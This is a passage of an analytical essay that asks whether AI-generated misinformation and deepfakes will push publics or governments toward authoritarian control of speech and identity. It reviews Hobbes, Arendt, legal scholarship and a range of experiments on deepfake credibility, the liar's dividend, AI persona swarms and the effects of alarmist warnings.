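# Will AI-Driven Misinformation Create Demand for AI-Enabled Authoritarian Control?

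## The claim and the terms it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) can write a news report, copy a politician's voice or produce film of an event that never took place, all in seconds and for almost nothing. Most public discussion of this concerns direct harm, such as misled voters and ruined reputations. Another worry is that if enough people lose confidence in what they read and see, they or their governments may turn to central control over what people publish and under whose name, and that AI will make this control cheap to run. *The New Information Wars*, a late-2025 essay in Quillette, describes this danger as "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm caused by treatment.

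A rival account keeps the controls and changes the cause. On that account, governments that already wanted power over speech have found a convenient reason for it, and would have found some other reason if the technology had never appeared. Both accounts predict new speech laws in the years after fakes become common, so the order of events cannot decide between them. It helps to split the claim into steps that evidence can test separately:

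1. Synthetic media spread widely.
2. Public knowledge becomes disordered.
3. People, or officials, come to fear the disorder.
4. They accept central control of content or identity, or actively seek it.
5. The control escapes independent review, and it lasts.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Fakes can circulate without confusing anyone who wasn't already confused. A frightened public can ask for better newspapers, and a court can strike down a censorship law a year after it passes.

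### Terms

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads deliberately. A law against misinformation also covers honest mistakes, while enforcing one against disinformation requires establishing what the speaker knew.

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered, whether or not they deceive anyone. A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video that shows a real person or event falsely and realistically. The word first referred to pornography with celebrities' faces inserted. In the law review article *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) extended it to all highly realistic digital forgery. They also coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because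 people who know that video can be forged have reason to doubt genuine video.

Epistemic disorder is a condition in which many people can no longer tell, or agree on, which sources and evidence to trust. Seger, in *Exploring epistemic security* (2022), describes the opposite, a society that can produce true information, tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and cooperate based on what it knows. Her example of the failure is an emergency text message warning of a nuclear strike on the nearest city, which the recipient cannot check and half assumes is a hoax. A population that has given up on every source is disordered even if no particular falsehood has caught on, whereas one that shares a single false belief is wrong but not disordered.

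Authoritarian control here means power over speech or identity that rulers can use against critics without effective independent review. Any type of government can hold such power, including an elected one. A strict law does not count if an independent court can overturn it.

### Older arguments of the same form

The idea that confusion about truth calls for a strong ruler is much older than computers. Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* (1651) during the English Civil War. According to Hanover College's *Thomas Hobbes (1588-1679)*, he blamed the war on Puritan clergy and politicians who trusted their private judgment and misled the people. Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that because actions come from opinions, whoever has the duty to keep the peace must also govern opinions. The sovereign therefore judges which doctrines favour peace, and decides who may speak to crowds and who examines books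 before publication. Hobbes grants that only truth should count in matters of doctrine, but he adds that a doctrine which destroys peace cannot be true, so the sovereign only has to test whether a doctrine favours peace.

Hobbes's argument depends on comparing the harms of powerful government with the harms of disorder. He answers the complaint that subjects of so powerful a ruler may be miserable by saying that the worst any government does to its people is "scarce sensible" beside the calamities of civil war. Anyone who applies this argument to deepfakes has to show that they cause disorder nearly that bad, and a fall in trust in the news is far less harmful than civil war. The ruler's incentives are also a problem. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (2022) points out that a state which offers protection in exchange for obedience benefits when citizens continue to feel threatened, because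 without some danger they get little in return for obeying. If the ruler also has the sole right to decide what is false, he can decide how serious the problem of falsehood is.

Hannah Arendt's account of totalitarianism contains no such bargain. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, Arendt writes that the ideal subject of totalitarian rule is a person for whom the distinctions between fact and fiction and between true and false no longer exist, rather than a convinced Nazi or Communist. In context, Arendt treats this confusion largely as a result of tyranny, though the sentence alone seems to support the five links, in which confusion comes first. Terror ruins the relations between people, ideological thinking ruins their relation to reality, and together they prepare the subjects that the regime needs. Arendt allows for both directions in the case of isolation, which may be where terror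 begins, is certainly where it grows best, and is always a result of it.

In *Hannah Arendt on manipulating mass psychology*, Hicks reproduces another passage from the book, which describes masses who would "believe everything and nothing" and did not much object to being deceived, since they assumed every statement was a lie anyway. People in that state do not ask for censorship. If Arendt is right about them, the effect to look for is weaker resistance to control, which a survey question about fear of deepfakes would probably miss.

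Chesney and Citron offer two routes from fakery to control. The first is close to Arendt's argument. When truth becomes a matter of opinion, power flows to the people whose opinions are most prominent, and leaders with authoritarian tendencies gain. They assert this more than they demonstrate it. The second route is their own and needs no decree. If anyone can cheaply fake a video of anyone else and no reliable detector exists, a person who can prove where they were and what they said is safer than one who cannot. Companies will sell that proof as an "immutable life log", a tamper-proof record of a customer's movements, surroundings and perhaps conversations. Politicians and celebrities will buy it first. Employers will then start to require it of staff, partly for protection and partly because it catches misconduct. People who refuse will be suspected of having something to hide, and some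 will give in.

The state becomes involved only later, when it seeks access to the data. Chesney and Citron thought that American police would probably need a warrant, given the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on phone location records, but that a warrant would let police learn more about a suspect than any government in history could. They doubted that many individuals would volunteer for such recording, and they left open whether its widespread use would do more good than harm. This was a prediction, and they had no data on how people respond to the threat of being faked. It does show how people could build a surveillance system to protect themselves, without anyone wanting a stronger state.

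*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) adds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push a society toward either too much state power or too little. The paper defines AGI as a system that matches skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. Its framework comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong enough to check each other. A society outside the corridor has either a "despotic Leviathan", a state that overpowers society, or an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights.

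AI could push a country into despotism by reducing the work that surveillance takes. Officers once reviewed footage after somebody reported a crime, but a model can watch every camera feed continuously, and governments could then punish every small infraction. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's 2022 recall over self-driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers regularly do. Once the software made each rolling stop visible to the regulator, the regulator no longer showed the tolerance it shows human drivers. Convincing deepfakes and autonomous AI agents also make identity checks "paramount", and the checks that might work, which combine biometrics, behaviour and cryptography, could also track everybody all the time.

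The same tools could also push a country out of the other side of the corridor. Private groups could use AI to hide their finances, invent identities and manipulate elections faster than officials can follow, and the state would lose legitimacy and reach. Bullock and colleagues do not say which outcome is more likely, and their argument is conceptual. There is a little evidence on what has moved countries across the corridor before. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, had AI models score twelve countries' histories decade by decade, and reports that the largest single moves came with ruptures that raised state power, such as the Chilean coup of 1973 and the Iranian revolution of 1979. Confusion about facts was hardly the main cause of these seizures of power. I would not rely on this result, because for most of the countries, changes in the models'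 state-power scores showed almost no correlation with changes in an established expert measure.

Fear of disorder can also lead people to support remedies other than censorship. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose book is the subject of Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, thinks both digital anarchy and digital totalitarianism threaten democracy. In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he argues that truth is bound to lose in a flood of pleasing information that is easy to produce. Hobbes could have agreed with that, but Harari's remedy is to build institutions that do the difficult work of finding things out, which doesn't require a single judge of doctrine.

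### Public demand or government initiative

The step from fear to control can start with the public or the government. In the public-led version, people encounter fakes, feel that they or their neighbours can no longer judge what is real, and support restrictions they would once have opposed. In the government-led version, officials want the restrictions and present false information as a danger serious enough to justify them, a move political scientists call securitization.

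Several kinds of evidence would help show whether the public or the government is leading the push for control. If the public leads, concern should rise before ministers draft a bill, and it should rise most among the people who have seen the most fakes. An experiment that shows deepfakes to a random half of its participants should find more support for control in that half. If the government leads, drafts of the law may well predate the fakes, countries with few fakes should legislate as readily as countries with many, and the law should cover much more than synthetic media. A law passed because the public fears forged video should also lead to prosecutions over forged video, so if the first defendants are reporters, that would suggest the government led.

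Mixed cases are harder to classify. Officials may warn about deepfakes, and people frightened by the warnings may then tell pollsters that they want the law. This looks like public demand, but the government partly created it. Only a study that separates exposure to fakes from exposure to warnings about them can distinguish their effects on demand.

Controls introduced for other reasons can also be mistaken for responses to misinformation. Quillette cites Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s as a clear example of governments overreacting to the new information environment. Parliament passed the law in November 2024, with fines of up to 50 million Australian dollars for platforms. Its stated aim was child safety, so it is weak evidence that fear of AI fakes leads to government control.

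### A worked example

Suppose that each of the five links has a 0.7 chance of holding, given that the links before it have held. The chance that all five hold is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about one in six. A story can seem likely at every step and still be unlikely as a whole, which is a useful corrective to a fluent telling of it.

The number is worthless as a forecast. The 0.7s are invented, and people usually judge each link separately and then multiply, which assumes that the links are independent. They almost certainly are not, because a country with weak courts and a captured press is more prone to disorder and also more likely to accept control and to keep it. If half of all countries are fragile, with a 0.9 chance at every link, and half are robust, with a 0.5 chance, the average for each link is still 0.7. But all five links then hold in about 59% of the fragile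 countries and 3% of the robust ones, or 31% overall, nearly double the first answer.

The multiplication also covers only one road to the outcome. A government can skip public demand altogether and legislate because it wants to, so the chance of authoritarian control may be far higher than the chance of the chain. For the causal claim, the quantity of interest is the difference that disorder makes:

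P(control, given disorder) − P(control, given no disorder).

In a country where disorder has already set in, three links remain. If each has a 0.7 chance of holding, the chance that disorder leads to AI-enabled authoritarian control is 0.34. Suppose the government also has a 0.30 chance of imposing such control for unrelated reasons. If the two routes are independent, the chance of control by at least one of them is 1 − (0.66 × 0.70), or about 0.54, so disorder raises the chance by 0.24. An observer who blamed disorder for every case of control that followed it would estimate its effect at more than twice the true size. Disorder could even lower the chance of control if it weakens the state in the way Bullock and colleagues describe and leaves it unable to control anything.

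### Judging whether a measure is authoritarian

Plenty of responses to synthetic media restrict somebody without being authoritarian. Five questions help to sort them:

1. Who decides what is false?
2. Can an independent body reverse the decision?
3. How wide is the measure's scope?
4. Does it reach criticism of rulers?
5. When does it end?

The two most important questions are whether a measure can be independently reversed and whether it extends to criticism, because the definition of authoritarian control depends on them. A narrow measure that fails both tests is worse than a broad one that passes them, so the answers cannot be added up into a score.

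Hobbes's sovereign is the extreme case in every respect. He makes the decisions, and nobody can reverse them, because each subject counts as the author of the sovereign's actions and so has no standing to accuse him. His authority covers all books and public speaking, including those of critics. It is also permanent, because Hobbes argues that subjects cannot declare it forfeit and that the sovereign cannot give away part of it without ruining the rest.

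Real proposals are more mixed, including those from people who worry about authoritarianism. Chesney and Citron want platforms to define what they ban, to spare satire, parody, art and education, to tell users when they remove a post, and to give them a real chance to appeal. These rules do well on scope and provide some review, although a platform that hears appeals against itself is not independent. The same article recommends that the president proclaim a new national emergency over foreign attempts to inject false information into American political debate. The proclamation would allow economic sanctions, backed by criminal penalties, largely at the president's discretion. The scope is fairly narrow, because the targets must be foreign. But the executive would decide what counts as false, and a foreign newspaper that criticised the president could become a target. Chesney and Citron also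 propose no end date, although by their count more than two dozen national emergencies were already in force in the summer of 2018.

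## What synthetic media have done to public knowledge and trust

The first two links of the chain are that synthetic media spread widely and that public knowledge becomes disordered. People often confuse four quantities that lie between these links: how much synthetic material exists, how many people see it, how many believe it, and how many stop trusting genuine evidence. The amount of synthetic material has grown very quickly, but there is much less evidence that the other three have grown with it.

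### How much there is and who sees it

American campaigns now use synthetic media routinely. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software over text and images from the websites, emails and X accounts of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. They found that detectable AI content increased significantly and that the campaigns using it often did not disclose it. They also cite an estimate that about 12% of the images in ordinary users' X posts about the 2024 presidential election were AI-generated. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That is more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, which implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000, so the multiple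 is large mostly because the practice was new.

A policy page drafted by a chatbot is synthetic but can be accurate, and many political deepfakes are jokes. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* describes an analysis of a Purdue University database of political deepfakes, most of which were not meant to mislead. Some of the creators were satirists, and others wanted to make a candidate look good.

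Even the suspected fakes that fact-checkers investigate are often judged to have little potential for harm. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, assessed 112 possible AI fakes that the British charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 66 had little or no potential for harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim. These judgments don't measure harm that occurred. Full Fact was certain of AI's involvement in only 33 of the 112 cases.

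### The argument that supply was never the limit

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that making misinformation cheaper to produce will change little, because production costs were not what limited it. Anyone could already invent a story for free, and most false posts went unnoticed. A small group of very active users reads most of the misinformation online. They tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they could find as much as they wanted before AI. People's attention is also limited, so a new fake has to displace something else, and AI has not made it much cheaper to reach people.

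The same paper also argues that AI is unlikely to do much harm by making misinformation more convincing. Photoshop could produce convincing forgeries decades ago, and AI helps honest journalists too. If AI makes both reliable and false stories slightly more convincing, someone who reads fifty reliable stories for every false one will gain far more true beliefs than false ones. Simon and colleagues estimate that the appeal of misinformation would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content before AI added more false beliefs than true ones.

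In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, a study of the April federal election, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) collected 187,778 image posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit over six days and ran them through a detector, which flagged 5.9% as AI-made. In a validation sample, the detector recognized 99.2% of real images but only 77.9% of synthetic ones, so the true share was probably nearer 6.6%. Livernoche and colleagues call all the flagged images deepfakes, although about half were non-political or benign, and some were only edited logos.

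On X, the detector flagged 7.9% of image posts as synthetic, and these drew 0.5% of the views. The average synthetic post got about a seventeenth as many views as the average other post. Politically harmful synthetic posts accounted for 0.1% of views, and the accounts that posted the most synthetic images tended to have small followings. This is what Simon and colleagues would predict. However, realistic images that imitated news, though uncommon, drew more views than most other political categories. The study left out video and private messages, where fakes might spread differently.

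The 2026 midterms offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that AI-generated ads failed to change voters' minds. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas, but the result alone can't show whether he would have won by more without the deepfakes.

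Some operators place stories in established news outlets, which spares them from having to build an audience. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, recounts how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write copy for them. They tried to place almost 100 stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published their copy. A count of articles doesn't show how many readers believed them.

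Simon and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that the effect could be larger elsewhere. This matters for the causal claim because the countries most likely to slide into authoritarian control are mostly outside that group.

### Swarms

The most serious challenge to the supply argument concerns fake people more than fake content. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a "swarm" as a group of AI agents that one operator can run as thousands of separate personas. The agents map a community, join it, and write in its slang. They try out many versions of a message and keep the ones that get a response, and they can continue for months. Older detection systems look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, so they can miss a swarm whose personas behave differently.

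A swarm would work by changing what people think their neighbours believe. Most of us treat agreement among many separate people as evidence, and it is good evidence only if they reached their views separately. Suppose *n* people each estimate some quantity, with a typical error of σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If 100 people make independent estimates, each with a typical error of 10 points, their average is off by about 1 point. A correlation of only 0.1 between their errors raises that to 3.3 points. If one operator controls all 100 voices, the correlation is 1 and the average is no more accurate than a single opinion, but readers still think they are seeing 100 different people's opinions.

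Simon and colleagues did not answer this argument. In a footnote, they mentioned chatbots that form relationships with people at scale and then feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside as speculation, which it was in 2023. Unlike one more false article, an agent that talks to somebody every day also gets around the limit on attention.

The evidence that swarms would persuade people is thin. Schroeder and colleagues note that language models have shifted deeply held beliefs in laboratory settings, but acknowledge that field experiments find modest changes in attitude, if any. Laboratory participants have agreed to read the whole argument, unlike people scrolling through a feed. Schroeder and colleagues' main historical case is the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions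 or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues blame slow and clumsy human labour, which AI would replace. But the result also fits the view that only people who already want such material pay attention to it, in which case better labour would not help much.

They also connect swarms to authoritarian rule. Agents could spread doubt about courts, election commissions and statistics offices until the public accepted "emergency" measures such as postponing an election. This scenario includes most of the five-link chain, but it is a projection, and they cite no country where it has happened.

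### Belief in fakes, and damage without belief

Deepfakes deceive many of the people who see them, but perhaps no more than an ordinary lie would. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports an experiment from autumn 2020 in which 5,724 Americans scrolled through a mock Facebook feed. Some of them saw a feed that included an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the scandal deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it as text. The video did not harm opinions of Warren significantly more than a conventional attack ad did.

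In a second task, participants tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. The more sensational a deepfake was, the more people spotted it. Only 21% spotted a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about a tax plan, while 89% spotted one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation.

The technology has improved a great deal since 2020. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026), 58.7% of participants were convinced that synthetic videos were real, and people who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than people with no familiarity. Asking a chatbot may not help either, since most of those the Brennan Center tested in 2026 could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. However, better fakes are not necessarily more effective than text. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool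 voters* covers an experiment with invented stories about Irish politicians, in which deepfakes may have had no advantage over the written version.

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) did find a difference between video and text. In an experiment with 2,085 participants, fake videos showing an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially worsened attitudes toward the politician and reduced intentions to vote for them, while text-only fakes did not. Crudely edited videos did as much harm as AI-generated ones. On this evidence, the danger comes from fake video in general, and AI matters mainly because it lowers the cost of making it. The results may differ from those of Barari and colleagues because most Americans in 2020 already had an opinion of Warren, the target in that study. In Dan's experiment, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage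 and in some cases removed it.

Fact-checks did much less in another experiment, which Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues ran in 2021 and published in 2026. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands answered three surveys within a week and watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

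Viewers rated both deepfakes as far less believable than the genuine speeches, yet they thought less of the politicians afterwards. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters. A fact-check made people even less likely to believe the video but did not repair the politicians' reputations. One possible reason this conflicts with Dan's findings is that viewers mainly learn from a correction that a video is false, and these viewers had already worked that out.

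This finding makes it less reassuring that 89% of people spotted the fake resignation video, because an outrageous fake can hurt its target without convincing anybody. But the damage had mostly faded by the end of the week, and the deepfakes did not change viewers' wider political beliefs. Americans who watched the Pelosi deepfake did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

### The bridge that did not collapse

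Those experiments measured harm to individual politicians. In *False failures, real distrust*, Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic media harm trust in government. In June 2023 they showed some of their 303 American and 310 Singaporean participants an AI-generated still image of a collapsed bridge, with a location in the participant's own country. The control group saw no image. Everyone then rated the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 to 5.

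Americans who saw the image averaged 3.48, against 3.19 for those who did not. The effect was small (*d* = 0.24, about a quarter of a standard deviation) and barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). In Singapore the averages were nearly the same, at 2.46 and 2.51. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a polarized American media environment primes people to blame the government, whereas Singapore's more centralized media maintain high trust in institutions.

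The effect in America was about 0.34 points larger than in Singapore, but a rough calculation from the published figures gives a standard error of about 0.2 for that difference, so it could easily be chance. The control group saw no picture, so the experiment can't show whether the fake had a different effect from a genuine photograph or any other bad news about bridges.

Someone who trusts the government less because they wrongly believe a bridge has collapsed is reasoning sensibly from a false premise, which is not quite epistemic disorder either. Their trust will presumably recover when they learn that the bridge is still standing, but the experiment did not test this.

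### The liar's dividend

Disorder in the stricter sense requires people to lose confidence in evidence that is true. The liar's dividend is the best-studied way this could happen. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) tested it in five survey experiments with 15,287 Americans. Participants learned of a real incident in which a politician had said something embarrassing. Some then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed political opponents.

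Among participants who read about the scandal, the false denials raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Neither denial raised support among participants who watched the scandal on video. In a November 2022 repeat of the experiment, blaming opponents did raise support among video viewers, by 0.14 standard deviations, but appealing to general uncertainty again did not.

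The difference probably arises because readers of a written report have to trust whoever wrote it, and a denial attacks that trust. A video seems to show the event itself, so to accept a denial, viewers have to believe that somebody forged the video. This protects video from denials only while people think forgery is difficult. Between the two video experiments, the share of respondents who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. This may explain why one denial began to work, although the second experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high.

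In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel found a large dividend for video in early 2024. Their 182 participants in Germany, most of them students, watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Those who then read a false claim that the video was a deepfake rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, while those who read an apology rated it at 2.97 and 3.01.

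However, an apology admits the conduct, so comparing denial with an apology is an easier test than comparing denial of a video with silence, as Schiff and colleagues did. Grohmann and colleagues also calculated that viewers' doubts about the footage accounted for 0.20 points of denial's 1.22-point advantage, or about a sixth. Most of the rest may reflect the harm done by admitting to being drunk at work. The footage was also unfamiliar to Germans and somewhat ambiguous, since people slur for other reasons. A liar's dividend for video probably exists, but this experiment overstates its size.

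Neither team found that the false claims lowered general trust in the media. Grohmann and colleagues did find that people who thought the footage was a deepfake trusted the media less (*r* = −0.20), but people who already distrust the media may be quicker to suspect a fake.

People also doubt genuine footage when no politician encourages them to. In Barari and colleagues' clip task, Republicans and Democrats disagreed more about the authentic videos than about the deepfakes. Half of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed a real recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president was authentic. For a real clip of Trump urging precautions against COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats.

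The task told participants to look for fakes, which would make anyone more suspicious, and partisans rejected unwelcome news long before 2020, so these results may not reflect damage done by deepfakes. Deepfakes may have given partisans a new excuse for rejecting news without making them reject it more often. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, an analysis of tweets about the Russian invasion of Ukraine, found people dismissing real videos and images as deepfakes and using the word as an insult for any information they disliked. It could not establish how common this was. Public warnings about disinformation can also lower trust in accurate news, so some doubt about real footage may come from the warnings rather than from fakes.

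### Rare events and small averages

Researchers have measured deception, short-lived damage to reputations, a small rise in distrust of one government, and a benefit to politicians who lie about evidence. The longest experiment lasted a week. None of these studies detected epistemic disorder, which is a condition of a whole population. For now, the second link depends on extrapolating from individual reactions to society, as does the swarms argument.

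Small average effects do not rule out occasional disasters. Suppose that one deepfake in a thousand does serious harm and the rest do none. A sample of 112, the size of the Full Fact collection, would then contain no serious case with probability

0.999¹¹² ≈ 0.89.

Researchers would miss the problem about nine times in ten. Yet if 10,000 such deepfakes circulated in a year, around ten would do serious harm. An average over thousands of posts, such as the Canadian average, can hide a case like this just as easily.

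The experiments also suggest that a serious case is most likely in the last days before a vote, when even damage that fades within a week can affect the result and a fact-check may arrive too late. In January 2024, 20,000 New Hampshire residents received a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden urged them to skip the state's primary. Anyone who believed it and stayed home could not vote after the primary ended, even if they then learned that the call was fake.

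## What people want when they fear manipulation

In April 2026, 83% of registered American voters said they were worried about people using free speech to spread disinformation and fake news, according to Napolitan News Service's *Fake News Is Less of a Threat Than Government Deciding What Is* (2026). The third link of the chain, that people come to fear the disorder, therefore seems fairly well supported in the United States, though it is easy to tell a pollster that you are worried. The fourth link, that people accept or seek central control, is much less certain, partly because it covers two different demands.

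People who fear manipulation may want a government or platform to remove false material, a leader who can ignore parliament and elections, or both. A committed democrat can want false posts removed and expect judges to supervise the removals, while someone who wants a strong leader may despise fact-checkers and hope the leader gets rid of them. Restrictions on content can leave independent review in place, but a leader who answers to neither parliament nor voters has already escaped much of it.

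### What a warning does

In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) measured both demands in an online survey experiment with 1,790 Americans on 9 May 2022. About a third first read an alarmist article about disinformation, written to resemble journalism. Another third read a "balanced" article that cited the same studies but added research showing that online disinformation has limited reach and effects. The rest read no article. Everyone answered the same questions, mostly on seven-point scales.

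The alarmist article raised the perceived threat of disinformation by 0.17 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32) and support for restrictive regulation by 0.19 points (0.01 to 0.38). It had no visible effect on support for democracy as a system of government (−0.03, interval −0.14 to 0.09). The index of that support combined six questions, including one on whether it would be good to have "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Readers became slightly less satisfied with how American democracy was working, but they were no less willing to accept election results or open debate.

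Both increases are small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the interval for regulation almost includes zero. The regulation scale combined a statement about government restrictions with statements about holding technology companies accountable for their users, so part of that scale's increase may reflect demand for stricter platforms.

The effects were small partly because people were already alarmed. Participants who read nothing rated the threat at 5.6 out of 7 on average, with a median of 6, which left little room for an article to raise it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suspect that years of warnings had already caused most of the alarm, and they expect the effects of repeated warnings to accumulate. That is possible, but they asked their questions minutes after people had read a single article, and the effect could just as well have faded by the next day.

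The balanced article produced a more surprising result. It lowered the perceived threat by 0.81 points, nearly five times as much as the alarmist article had raised it, yet support for regulation stayed where it was (0.02, with an interval of −0.16 to 0.20). Among participants who read nothing, those who saw a greater threat also wanted more regulation (*r* = 0.37). Using the published standard deviations, that works out at

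0.37 × (1.78 / 1.41) ≈ 0.47

points of support for every point of threat. If the sense of threat caused the support, the balanced article should have cut support by about 0.81 × 0.47 ≈ 0.38 points, which is well outside the interval.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that demand for protection rises more readily after an alarm than it falls after reassurance. But the alarmist article also described how governments had reacted to disinformation, which may have made readers think of regulation without frightening them much. In either case, reassuring people may not undo the demand for control that earlier warnings produced.

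Only parts of this experiment have been repeated. In *Too Much Alarmism?*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues tested similar messages on 2,300 people in Austria and another 2,300 in the Czech Republic. In their preliminary results, the alarmist message again raised perceived threat. It also increased polarization but did not reduce satisfaction with democracy. Their listed outcomes do not include support for restricting speech, so the evidence for the 0.19-point effect still appears to come from one American sample.

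Eberl and colleagues also separated a balanced message from a reassuring one, and it was the reassuring one that lowered the perceived threat. This may explain the size of the American result. When Jungherr and Rauchfleisch piloted their balanced article with a small group, readers rated the problem it described at only 2.19 out of 7, so it probably came across as reassurance. A milder approach can also work. In *Is the alarm on deception ringing too loudly?*, a warning that put the threat in context and helped people recognize reliable news made misinformation seem less prominent.

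ChatGPT came out six months after the American experiment, so few participants can have had AI-written disinformation in mind. The closest later test is in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024). In June 2024, the researchers gave 497 Americans short descriptions of campaigns using AI to deceive voters. Of these readers, 38% agreed that the development and use of powerful AI "should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being", compared with 29% of a control group of the same size that read nothing. The readers also felt less personal control, but they did not think elections were any less fair.

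In a further experiment with 4,451 people, Jungherr and colleagues told participants which party was behind the deception. Democrats' support for halting AI rose whichever party was responsible, but neither partisans nor independents thought significantly worse of that party. Voters may find it easier to support a ban on AI than to punish the politicians who misuse it.

This reaction does not fit the chain very well. The chain depends on people accepting more government use of AI, but a government that halted AI would give up the technology that is supposed to make censorship and surveillance cheap. The result may depend, though, on which remedies the survey offered. People who have just read about a danger may agree to whatever strict remedy they are offered next, and Jungherr and colleagues did not ask about a strong leader.

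### Worry about other people

Much of the fear is about other people's judgment. Third-person perception is the belief that media influence other people more than oneself. This belief could make control attractive to people who feel safe from manipulation, because they would expect the rules to protect the gullible with little burden on sensible people like themselves.

*Support for deepfake regulation* (Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta, 2025) reports a survey of 1,361 people in Switzerland in September 2023. On average, participants thought deepfakes influenced the Swiss population more than their own opinion. They rated the influence on the population at 4.70 on a seven-point scale and the influence on themselves at 3.53, a fairly large gap (*d* = 0.77).

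Presumed influence on others was only weakly linked to support for regulation. With other factors held constant, each extra point of presumed influence was associated with 0.07 points more support, while living in the French-speaking part of the country was associated with 0.38 points more. The earlier studies that Vogler and colleagues review had mixed results. Chung and Wihbey found that presumed influence on others predicted support for platform regulation in the United States, Britain and South Korea. Jang and Kim found that Americans with a stronger third-person perception favoured media literacy programmes but not regulation.

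The Swiss figure probably understates the link, because the model also controlled for how risky people thought deepfakes were. People who believed that others were easily influenced saw greater risks to the media and the economy, and people who saw those risks wanted more regulation. If the belief about others leads people to see these risks, the link should include both indirect effects. Based on the published coefficients, the effect through perceived media risk adds 0.31 × 0.33 ≈ 0.10 and the effect through perceived economic risk adds 0.37 × 0.26 ≈ 0.10, which would raise the total association from 0.07 to about 0.27. This is still a correlation, and people who dislike deepfakes may rate them badly on every question.

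The strongest predictor of support in the Swiss survey was the belief that deepfakes can create fake news and undermine trust in the media (β = 0.27). This is about as close as a survey question gets to measuring fear of epistemic disorder, so the result favours the chain. But the belief that deepfakes could manipulate elections and referendums did not predict support once the model included the other risks. Vogler and colleagues suggest that people who see a danger to politics may doubt that politicians can fix it.

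Support for regulation was high, and agreement that deepfakes should be banned averaged 5.28 out of 7. Yet Switzerland rejected specific regulation of deepfakes in 2025, even though Swiss citizens can influence legislation through referendums. Many people will agree with a ban in a survey without caring enough to make a government pass one.

### What pollsters ask

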